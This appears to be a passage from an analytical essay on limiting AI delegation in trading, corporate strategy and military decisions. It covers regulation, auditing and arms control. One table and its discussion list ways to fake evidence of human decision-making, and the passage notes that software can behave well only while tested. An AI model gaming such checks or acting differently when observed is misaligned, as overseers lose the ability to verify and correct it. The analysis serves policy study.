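Knight lost about 7% of the total value of its unwanted positions. At that rate, an automatic cap of $100 million on those positions would have kept the loss to about $7 million, even if nobody had understood the fault until the next day.

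Knight bore most of the harm itself. The losses pushed it to the edge of bankruptcy, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013). Investors rescued the firm within days with $400 million, in return for most of its shares, and it merged with a rival the next year. In 37 stocks, Knight made over half of all trades by volume while the price moved more than 10%, which gave some other traders worse prices and others better ones.

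Knight had strong reasons to avoid this, including an earlier warning, but it didn't. In October 2011, it accidentally used test data in live trading and lost nearly $7.5 million. It fixed that fault without considering whether other systems could fail in a similar way. A large *L* therefore doesn't guarantee caution if managers underestimate it.

### One order through the checks

The SEC already required the checks that Knight lacked. Its *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) introduced the Market Access Rule, which covers any broker that can trade directly on an exchange, whether for itself or for customers. In *Strengthening Equity Market Structure and Protecting Investors*, a speech given when the SEC adopted the rule, Commissioner Aguilar (2010) said that closely connected markets and competitive pressure for speed had created a risk from mistakes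 and even "mere sloppiness".

The rule requires automatic checks that stop orders with an unreasonable price or size, orders that look like duplicates, and orders that would take a customer or the broker over a preset financial limit. The broker chooses the thresholds, and its chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply with the rule.

Suppose an AI agent working for an investment fund decides to buy 2,000 shares of a large company at up to $50.20 each, or at most $100,400 in total. The limits below are invented, except for the exchange's price band and the market-wide threshold.

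| Check | Limit | This order | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | Within 3% of the last trade, at $50 | 0.4% above | Pass |
| Size | 10,000 shares | 2,000 shares | Pass |
| Duplicates | 20 identical orders a minute | 1 | Pass |
| Fund's credit | $5 million | $4.2 million used, $4.3 million after the order | Pass |
| Broker's own capital limit | $200 million | $150 million used | Pass |
| Exchange's price band | $47.50 to $52.50 | $50.20 | Pass |
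| Market-wide halt | S&P 500 down 7% | Down 2% | Pass |

The order goes through, although the company may be a terrible investment. If a fault then makes the agent repeat the order endlessly, the first seven orders pass, but the broker's software blocks the eighth because it would take the fund to $5,003,200. This works even if nobody knows why the agent is repeating the order. If the fault instead makes the agent offer $500 a share, the price check blocks the first order.

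European Union rules that took effect in 2018 require firms that trade by algorithm to have similar checks, including limits on the number of messages they send. Firms must also test their software, monitor it as it trades, and have a "kill" function that can cancel all their open orders at once.

These rules apply whether an order comes from a person, a simple program or a language model. Regulators have added few rules specific to AI. In 2023 the SEC proposed a rule on conflicts of interest when brokers use predictive technology with customers, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025. The EU's AI Act doesn't list trading among its high-risk uses. India has gone further with a framework for retail investors that it announced in 2025. If an algorithm's users can't see its logic, its provider must register as a research analyst and keep a research report on it, so someone has to explain the strategy,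 which the American checks don't require.

Rules that require checks don't ensure that firms build them properly. The main parts of the Market Access Rule had applied to Knight for a year before its failure, and its chief executive had signed a defective certificate without noticing the defect. Knight later paid $12 million in the first case the SEC (2013) brought under the rule, less than 3% of what it had already lost.

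In May 2022 a trader at Citigroup in London who meant to sell $58 million of shares created an order for $444 billion by mistake. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority found that the bank's controls blocked $255 billion of it. The trader dismissed a pop-up containing 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 lines were visible, and an algorithm sold $1.4 billion of shares before he cancelled the rest. The automatic blocks prevented most of the damage, but the bank still sold 24 times what it intended because it had set some limits too high and let a person click past others.

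### Whether halts calm a market

Pre-trade controls stop one firm's mistake, but a crash can develop even when every order looks reasonable on its own, so markets also use circuit breakers. After the flash crash, American exchanges began pausing trading in a share that moved 10% within five minutes. Starting in 2013, price bands replaced these pauses. Shares in most large companies cannot trade more than 5% above or below their average price over the previous five minutes, though the bands are wider near the close. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that share stops for five minutes on every exchange.

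The market-wide circuit breakers compare the S&P 500 with its previous close. A fall of 7% or 13% stops all share trading for 15 minutes, unless it happens after 3:25 p.m. A fall of 20% ends trading for the day.

The bands had their hardest early test on 24 August 2015, when share prices fell sharply at the opening. The SEC's staff counted 1,278 pauses in 471 shares and exchange-traded funds, which are funds that trade like shares. The pauses prevented trades at a penny. Each may have made sense for the share concerned, but together they left traders without the prices they needed. Market makers price a fund by looking at the shares it owns, so they had to guess a fund's value when some of those shares had stopped trading. Many market makers withdrew, and some funds fell by more than a third while the shares they owned fell far less.

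In March 2020, as the pandemic spread, the market-wide breaker halted trading on four days.

| Date | S&P 500 at the halt | S&P 500 at the close |
|---|---|---|
| 9 March | −7% | −7.6% |
| 12 March | −7% | −9.5% |
| 16 March | −7% | −12.0% |
| 18 March | −7% | −5.2% |

The index never reached the 13% threshold. A working group set up by the exchanges concluded that the halts had calmed the market and that the thresholds were about right. That may be true, but the exchanges were judging their own rules, and nobody knows how those days would have gone without a halt. The halts didn't stop prices from falling, but they aren't meant to, and investors had good reason to think companies were worth less in a pandemic.

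A halt could also make a crash worse if traders rush to sell before it begins, which economists call the magnet effect. China seemed to provide an example in January 2016. Its new breaker stopped trading for 15 minutes after a fall of 5% and for the whole day after a fall of 7%. On the two days it was triggered, the fall reached 7% within minutes of trading resuming, and the regulator suspended the system after four days. The thresholds were so close together that anyone who still wanted to sell after the first halt had to hurry. But Chinese shares were already falling, so this doesn't prove that the breaker caused the rush.

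Other evidence is mixed. David Cho and colleagues found in 2003 that prices on the Taiwan Stock Exchange rose faster as they approached the daily upper limit, but found only weak evidence of a similar effect at the lower limit. In 2019, Nikolaus Hautsch and Akos Horvath found that the American single-stock pauses interrupted price trends and helped traders work out what a share was worth, but that volatility and trading costs rose afterwards. These pauses therefore mainly gave people time to reconsider, and "cooling off" is a poor description of them.

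### What a cap can replace

In trading, caps can replace a judgment about each decision because the size of the order, the amount the firm has already committed, and the price's distance from normal are all known when the firm acts. The rules bind every broker, so following them doesn't put a firm at a disadvantage. Every order also has to pass through a broker and an exchange, where a computer can stop it, but the decisions of rival boards and governments don't pass through any shared checkpoint.

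These limits don't make firms follow the cautious order. Firms delegated first, regulators added limits later, and the speed race continued. A cap can even encourage early delegation. In the two-firm game with *L* and *E* both at 4, the firms were in an assurance game and could earn 10 each if both waited. If a cap halves both losses to 2, each firm earns more by delegating, whatever its rival does. Both therefore delegate and earn 6 each, which is more than the 2 they would earn by both delegating without a cap, but less than they would earn by both waiting. A regulator that wants firms to wait would have to forbid delegating or make the cap so tight that delegating isn't worthwhile.

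The nearest equivalent of a credit limit for strategic decisions is a spending cap. A company could let an AI agent commit $50 million a year to acquisitions and require the board to approve anything beyond that. The cap would have to count debts, guarantees and promises of future payment as well as cash. Otherwise it would miss some commitments, as Knight's position limits did when they ignored orders it had sent but not yet completed. The cap would also have to cover all the company's agents together, or ten agents could commit $500 million a year.

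Staged commitments limit losses by delaying most of the spending until some evidence arrives. Suppose a company plans a $500 million acquisition with a 20% chance of losing everything, so its expected loss is $100 million. It could first buy a stake for $50 million and decide on the rest a year later. If the company has a 60% chance of discovering a bad deal within that year, the expected loss falls to $46 million. If that chance is only 10%, the expected loss falls to $91 million. Staging therefore helps least with decisions that are hardest to check, unless the company can wait much longer between stages.

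A compulsory delay works like a circuit breaker, except that it takes effect before the damage occurs. American antitrust law already makes companies wait, usually for 30 days, before completing a large merger. The wait gives directors time to find false figures or a missing contract. But like the minimum period for share offers, it relieves only the pressure to act quickly.

For some decisions, a rule could cap a quantity that has little to do with the worst harm:

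| Decision | What a rule could cap | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Setting prices | The change in a day or a month | A price that stays too high for years |
| Buying a company | Money and debt committed | Years of managers' attention, and better deals passed over |
| Releasing an AI model | The number of users at each stage | Great harm by one user |
| Answering a military attack | The number of weapons fired | The enemy's reply |

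Halving a trading limit roughly halves the worst possible loss, but letting an AI fire one nuclear weapon instead of two doesn't halve the risk of a wider war. The only nuclear limit that clearly helps is zero, which means leaving the decision to humans.

A strategic decision to do nothing also can't trigger a limit. Many programs worsened the flash crash by withdrawing their offers, and no pre-trade check could have stopped them because there was no order to block. Schapiro asked whether firms that normally act as market makers should have to keep trading in bad times. A similar duty for strategy would be much harder to write. If an AI keeps a company out of a new market for five years, it spends nothing and breaks no cap, but the decision could still ruin the company.

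## What rules and agreements could keep rivals to a cautious order?

A cautious order limits what an AI may decide. Outsiders can check such limits much less easily than limits on what an AI agent is able to do, such as a spending cap.

Limits on what an AI can access are easier to check than rules about who makes a decision. An agent without the company's bank passwords can't pay anyone, and an inspector can test this by ordering it to make a payment and seeing whether it fails. But if rival firms agree that only people may choose which companies to buy, a firm that obeys and a firm that cheats could own the same model, run it on the same chips and announce the same purchase. Outsiders couldn't tell from this whether a person or the AI had made the choice.

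Limiting what AI is physically able to do can help. If launching a missile takes two officers with keys and the launcher has no link to any outside computer, software can't launch it alone, and an inspector could verify the wiring. But that inspection wouldn't show whether the officers take orders from a president who always follows an AI's advice.

Proving that a person made the decision therefore takes more than a signature. The person must also have had the time and information to choose differently, and have been willing to reject a bad recommendation. Willingness is the hardest to prove, because a person who received good advice had no reason to reject it.

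### Evidence that a person decided

| Evidence | What it can show | How to fake it |
|---|---|---|
| Tamper-evident log | Nobody has changed the record since | Enter false information from the start, or decide off the record |
| Minimum deliberation time | Days passed between the advice and the decision | Have the AI file proposals early and in bulk |
| Named human decider | Someone will answer for the decision | Employ someone to sign |
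| Resident auditor | How people behave in meetings | Settle the matter before the meeting |
| Inspection | What the AI can control on that day | Change the settings afterwards |

In a tamper-evident log, each entry includes a short code computed from the entry before it, so changing an old entry makes the later codes wrong. A company could send the latest code to a regulator or a rival every day. The code reveals nothing about the company's strategy, but in a dispute the company could open its log and prove that it hadn't changed the entries since sending the code. This wouldn't expose an entry that was false when it was written, such as "the board chose option B after discussion" when no discussion took place.

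A waiting period can be checked from timestamps, but it is easy to evade. Suppose an agreement requires 48 hours between an AI's recommendation and a commander's order. The AI could file 500 contingency plans on Monday, and by Wednesday the commander would have a plan for almost any event that could be ordered without further delay.

Naming a responsible person gives them a reason to be careful, but they may sign anyway, as Knight Capital's chief executive did with his defective certificate. During the American foreclosure crisis, an employee of the lender GMAC testified that he signed about 10,000 documents a month, which left him roughly one minute for each even if he did nothing else. An auditor can catch this by counting signatures. Counting rejections works less well, because a company can have its AI include some obviously bad proposals for people to reject.

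Auditors who work inside a company see more than visitors do, though they can miss a lot. An American bank regulator had examiners stationed at Wells Fargo while its staff opened millions of accounts that customers hadn't asked for. The regulator later found in its own review that it had known of 700 whistleblower complaints in 2010 and hadn't followed them up properly.

An inspection of an AI system can quickly go out of date, because a company can change the AI's permissions in minutes, whereas hiding a missile factory takes months. Software can also behave well only while it is being tested. Volkswagen's software, for example, detected emissions tests and cut the car's pollution until they ended.

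A better inspection might test the directors. The inspector could switch off the AI for a day, then ask them to explain their last major decision and make progress on the next one. Directors who had only been approving the AI's decisions would struggle. A company that wanted to cheat would have to keep its directors well informed and practised at making decisions, which is much of what the rule is for. But the test wouldn't detect directors who can make these decisions and usually leave them to the AI.

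Employees may be the best source of evidence because they know whether a person or an AI made a decision. The SEC pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects in large cases, and a regulator could offer similar rewards for reporting secret delegation to AI. Such rewards would become less useful as companies delegate more, because a company that has replaced its strategists with AI has fewer people who could report it.

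Several weak checks can together make a cheat likely to be caught. If each of four checks has a 30% chance of exposing a cheat in a given year, and they work independently, the chance that at least one does is 76%. They probably aren't independent, because one well-staged board meeting could put a false record in the log and fool both the auditor and the inspector, so the real chance is probably lower.

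### What the law requires

Five arrangements show how far governments and companies have got:

| | Binding? | Must a person make the decision? | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes, mostly from December 2027 | No, but people must be able to intervene | National regulators |
| Utah prescribing pilot | Yes, for one company | For the first 100 patients | Doctors |
| White House Accord | No | No | Auditors that the companies hire |
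| Resident evaluators | By agreement with each company | No | METR and three other groups |
| UN talks on autonomous weapons | No agreement yet | Undecided | Nobody yet |

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires human oversight of high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring. Developers must design these systems so that people can understand the systems' limits, stay alert to automation bias, ignore an output and stop the system. Organisations that use them must assign oversight to people with the right training and authority, and must keep logs for at least six months. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has agreed to postpone them to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

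The EU AI Act lets AI make decisions as long as a person can step in. A bank, for example, may let AI reject loan applications if a trained employee could stop it. The Act also leaves out the decisions that a cautious order would hand to AI last. It doesn't list acquisitions or corporate strategy as high-risk, and it exempts military and national security uses.

An older European law comes closer to limiting delegation. The General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to important decisions based solely on automated processing. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in the case of a woman who was refused a bank loan after the German credit agency SCHUFA gave her a poor score. The court held that producing the score counts as an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Courts can therefore treat a decision as delegated even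 if a person formally made it. But they need someone with a reason to complain and a way to see how heavily the lender relied on the score. A lender's past decisions can show that, but a company that makes one acquisition every few years makes too few decisions to reveal a pattern.

Utah has written a cautious order into a permit. Becker's Hospital Review's *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026) describes a state-approved trial in which an AI from the company Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments. It can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. A doctor must approve every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 400, the doctor reviews each prescription after it is issued, and from then on checks a weekly sample.

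Those numbers can rule out frequent mistakes but not rare ones. If the doctor finds no harmful errors in 100 prescriptions, the true rate could still be as high as 3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. After 500 prescriptions without one, it could still be as high as 0.6%, which is probably good enough for acne cream. The same permit wouldn't work for acquisitions, which are too rare and too hard to score.

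### What AI companies have promised

On 29 September 2026, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI in general. Each company promised internal controls to monitor what its models can do and whether they are aligned, a team to make sure the controls work, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee to oversee the results. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". The Accord is voluntary and has no penalties.

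The companies have since agreed on dates. According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026), each will form its safety team, hire its auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies "aim" to have held a meeting of the board committee by then. The agreed dates include no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

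None of the four promises limits which decisions a company may hand to AI. A company could let its models choose when to train a successor and still keep all four promises. The auditors might notice such a change, but the Accord doesn't require anyone to publish the auditors' findings, so rivals might not hear of it.

Resident evaluators are a more promising way to learn who makes the decisions. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced that six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, would get access much like an employee's. It compared them to resident bank examiners. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI announced a similar arrangement with METR, Apollo Research and two other groups in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The four groups work within agreed limits and publish independently, though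 OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

METR now works inside both companies. It could in principle tell each company whether people at the other still make the largest decisions, without revealing what those decisions were. Neither company has said that this is part of METR's job. Delays in publication would also weaken the arrangement, because companies in a race have less reason to hold back if they would be slow to learn that a rival had stopped doing so. Six people can't follow every decision in a large company, so they would need to know in advance which ones to watch.

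### A model of the Accord

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), the economist Li Gan examines whether the Accord would slow the race between developers. Gan models three labs that each choose what share of their computing power to spend on making AI more capable. Arriving first improves a lab's chance of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any lab destroys what all of them have at stake.

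Delay usually lowers the risk in this model, because safety researchers learn more before each new level of capability. A lab accepts another month of delay only if that month reduces the total hazard by at least a certain amount:

- for a racing lab, *N* × *r* + *κ* × (*N* − 1) × *π*
- under a common rule that binds every lab, *r*

*N* is the number of labs and *r* is the monthly discount rate, 0.25%. The first term is three times *r* because each lab counts only a third of the hazard its own speed adds. In the second term, *κ* is how much a month's head start raises a lab's odds of winning (7.5%), and *π* is the prize's share of everything the labs have at stake (50%). A racing lab therefore wants an 8.3% reduction for each month it waits, 33 times what the labs would accept under a common rule.

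| | Computing power spent on capability | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 50% | 75% |
| One lab almost stops, its rivals respond | 0.06% for one, 35% for the others | 57% |
| All labs raise safety spending from 5% to 25% | 75% | 54% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 47% |
| Common rule, no limit on delay | 0.06% | 6% |

The Accord sets no limit on speed, so in the model it doesn't slow the race. Its audits might push labs to spend more on safety, but the labs would then race faster because racing would be less dangerous. If audits made safety research 25% more productive, the risk at the old speed would fall from 75% to 63%, but the labs would speed up and raise it again to 66%. Delegation could follow the same pattern, since an audit that makes an AI's mistakes rarer also lowers *L* and makes early delegation more attractive.

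One surprising result is that if every lab immediately published its discoveries about capability, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace of the common rule. Gan notes that in practice labs release discoveries late and keep some research private, and that foreign rivals could read what they publish.

The percentages are only illustrations. The 75% comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan chose the value of *κ* that makes racing labs spend exactly half their computing power on capability. With a starting risk of 25%, a common rule cuts the risk by 21 percentage points instead of 69. The conclusion about the Accord is close to an assumption, because the labs choose only their speed and the Accord doesn't restrict it.

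The labs in Gan's model also choose their speed once and can't react to each other, so the model leaves out the main way auditors could slow a race, which is to show each lab that its rivals are holding back. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms do react, and restraint is easier to sustain when they see rivals' hidden systems sooner. The Accord might therefore do more than Gan's model predicts if the auditors' findings reach the other companies, and about as little as it predicts if they don't.

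### Talks on autonomous weapons

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty with 128 member states. At a conference in Geneva in November 2026, a clear majority backed a proposal to negotiate a binding agreement by 2028, and a dozen states supported doing so within a year. *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons* (Le Poidevin, 2026) had reported beforehand that both countries looked set to oppose such talks.

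The convention works by consensus, so any member can block a decision. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the text was weakened on the last night. A "protocol" became an "instrument containing binding and non-binding elements". At about 2 a.m. on 21 November, the draft still said that states would "negotiate" an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". By 3:30, after Russian objections, the prohibitions were gone and states would only "elaborate" the instrument. Løvold supports a treaty, but *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) describes much the same outcome.

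Even the strongest proposal dealt with weapons, which are a matter of tactical autonomy, so it wouldn't have stopped a general from letting software plan a campaign. The nuclear powers' promises of human control remain separate statements that nobody verifies.

States that want a treaty could negotiate one outside the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Campaigners against landmines took this route in the 1990s after talks under that convention failed to produce a ban. Most of the world joined the resulting 1997 treaty, but the United States, Russia and China never did. In 2025 five of Russia's neighbours, Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland, announced that they would leave because they feared an attack by Russia, which had kept its mines. Norway, which also borders Russia, stayed. So even after decades, a treaty without the main rivals can lose the members that feel the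 most pressure.

### Why a state should want its rival to keep control

A government might resent limits on its own AI but still want its enemy to have them, because if the enemy's AI mistakes an exercise for an invasion, the enemy's missiles could hit the government's own cities. The United States and the Soviet Union recognised a similar shared interest in 1971, when they signed an agreement that required neither to give up any weapons but committed each to maintain and improve its safeguards against accidental or unauthorised use of its own nuclear weapons.

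In the two-firm game, an agreement to wait is worth more when *E*, the harm that each side's delegation does to the other, is larger, even though *E* gave neither side a reason to hold back. Each side earns 10 if both wait and 10 − *L* − *E* if both delegate, so the agreement is worth *L* + *E* to each. With *L* at 2, that is 6 when *E* is 4 and 42 when *E* is 40, although each side would still gain 1 by cheating if the other never found out.

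A larger *E* also makes cheating riskier if the other side responds by delegating permanently. At an *E* of 4, cheating is worthwhile only if it stays secret for more than 86% of the future. At an *E* of 40, the threshold rises to 98%. The case for a deal is therefore strongest where a rival's mistakes would hurt most, as in nuclear decisions and perhaps the development of very powerful AI. It is weak for acquisitions, because a company may be glad when its rival's AI buys a bad business.

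A government can want its rival to hold back without holding back itself. It may also suspect that a rival who recommends human control mainly hopes to slow it down. The rival may sincerely want human control and also want to slow the other side down. A deal can still help both sides as long as each can check on the other.

### How AI compares with past arms control

Arms control has worked best when inspectors could measure something. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, give the example of the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty. It banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but allowed the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons from their warheads. No instrument can tell a human decision from an AI's in that way. Researchers who study the inner workings of AI models can't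 yet produce evidence about the models' behaviour that all experts would accept.

Fujimoto and Benz also describe three differences between nuclear weapons and AI that the statesman Henry Kissinger and the political scientist Graham Allison identified. Governments led the development of nuclear weapons, but companies lead the development of AI. Bombs need large physical facilities, while AI is digital. AI also changes so fast that a treaty could be out of date before diplomats finish it. The second difference is smaller for training the largest models, because modern AI depends on enormous data centres that satellites can see. But an organisation can give an existing model more authority without building a new data centre.

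Without verification, a country can sign an agreement and secretly break it. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention banned biological weapons but did not provide for inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly ran a huge weapons programme for years after signing it.

In *The Tragedy of Productivity*, Dasdan (2025) argues that AI is harder to control than nuclear, biological or chemical weapons in eight respects, including low barriers to entry, the lack of substitutes, and the difficulty of verification and of separating civilian from military uses. As evidence that competition overwhelms restraint, Dasdan cites the war in Ukraine, where both sides went from dozens of drones a month to thousands within two years, despite international talks on weapons.

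The comparison is fair for AI as a whole, but a cautious order requires much less than giving up AI. A general who is not allowed to let AI choose a strategy can still take its advice, so a substitute exists. The army also keeps its drones, and civilian industry keeps its models. Verification, however, remains as hard as Dasdan thinks, or harder.

Dasdan's framework also assumes that a party is always better off breaking an agreement than keeping it, whatever the others do. That holds in the two-firm game when *L* is below 3, but not in an assurance game, where each party does best by keeping the agreement if the others keep it too. AI developers who say they would slow down together may be in an assurance game. If so, they need reassurance that the others will slow down more than they need the threat of punishment.

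Fujimoto and Benz think it may be too early for formal limits and instead suggest confidence-building measures, which reduce risk through openness and cooperation. For example, two governments could tell each other which military decisions they reserve for people and which people make them. Either could lie, but each would at least learn what the other considers dangerous.

### Antitrust law

In September 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for "pacing the frontier", or slowing the development of AI so that safety research and institutions can catch up. Fudenberg and Koh report that Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk soon voiced support, and that more than 1,300 computer scientists asked the US government to back an international effort to develop the tools for doing this. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a public campaign called Team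 Human, which wants an international agreement to slow AI down.

Competitors who agree to slow down may break the law. On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown. The Associated Press reported that Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work did not need to wait for one.

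Good intentions are a weak defence against an antitrust charge. In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected an engineers' association's argument that its ban on competitive bidding was justified because price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The Court reasoned that antitrust law is based on the assumption that competition is good, and that any exceptions are up to Congress. An agreement among firms to keep people in charge of acquisitions might face the same objection if AI would make those decisions more cheaply.

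The simplest answer is for the government to make the rule. Companies that obey a law haven't made an agreement with one another, and American courts generally protect their right to lobby for it together. Gan adds that Justice Department guidance weighs the benefits of joint research and technical standards against the harm, so companies would be safer agreeing on safety standards than on prices or output. In a US Chamber of Commerce publication from November, most of the antitrust experts who answered opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance would help honest companies but wouldn't stop subscribers from suing.

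### Outsiders, incumbents and lost benefits

The Accord's six signatories don't include Amazon, Microsoft or any Chinese developer. An agreement can survive some outsiders if they are too far behind to win anything important. It can also bind them by controlling access to something they need, as exchanges do with traders. The EU's AI Act, for example, covers foreign companies that sell AI systems in Europe, but not an outsider that uses AI to plan its own strategy at home.

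Signatories can also agree beforehand what to do if an outsider races ahead. Britain, France and the United States did this in their 1936 naval treaty, which limited battleships to 35,000 tons but let them build larger ones if another country did. Japan had refused to sign, and in 1938 the three used the clause to raise the limit to 45,000 tons. Such a clause makes signing safer, but it also means one outsider can end everyone's restraint. It also depends on signatories being able to see what the outsider has done, and a delegated decision is much easier to hide than a battleship.

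Another objection is that leading companies want rules because rules keep out new competitors. Fudenberg and Koh mention critics who fear that government intervention would mainly protect these companies' profits. An audit that costs $5 million a year takes 0.025% of revenue at a company with $20 billion in sales and 25% at one with $20 million. A regulator can exempt small companies, but some of them may be the desperate companies most willing to gamble. Requiring a person to make the largest decisions would favour leading companies less, since a start-up's founder can make those decisions without hiring anyone.

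A rule that serves AI labs' own interests isn't necessarily bad. The labs in Gan's calculation care only about their own prospects, and all of them would gain from a common rule. But the calculation leaves out customers, so we can't conclude from it that the public would gain too.

The public might lose a great deal by waiting. In Gan's model, the common rule stretches the race from 18 months to 69, which would delay any medical advances from the most capable AI by more than four years. The delay may be worth it to avoid a 75% chance of catastrophe, but that is much less obvious if the chance is 5%. The public would lose less under a rule about who decides than under a rule about speed, because people would still have AI's advice and give up only what full delegation would add. Even that loss could be large where AI already decides better than people, as it may for some decisions that can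 be checked.

Lawmakers could limit the loss by letting a rule expire after, say, five years unless they renew it, or by loosening it as evidence arrives, as Utah does. When a rule covers decisions that nobody can score, they would have to choose whether to renew it without knowing what losses it had caused or prevented.
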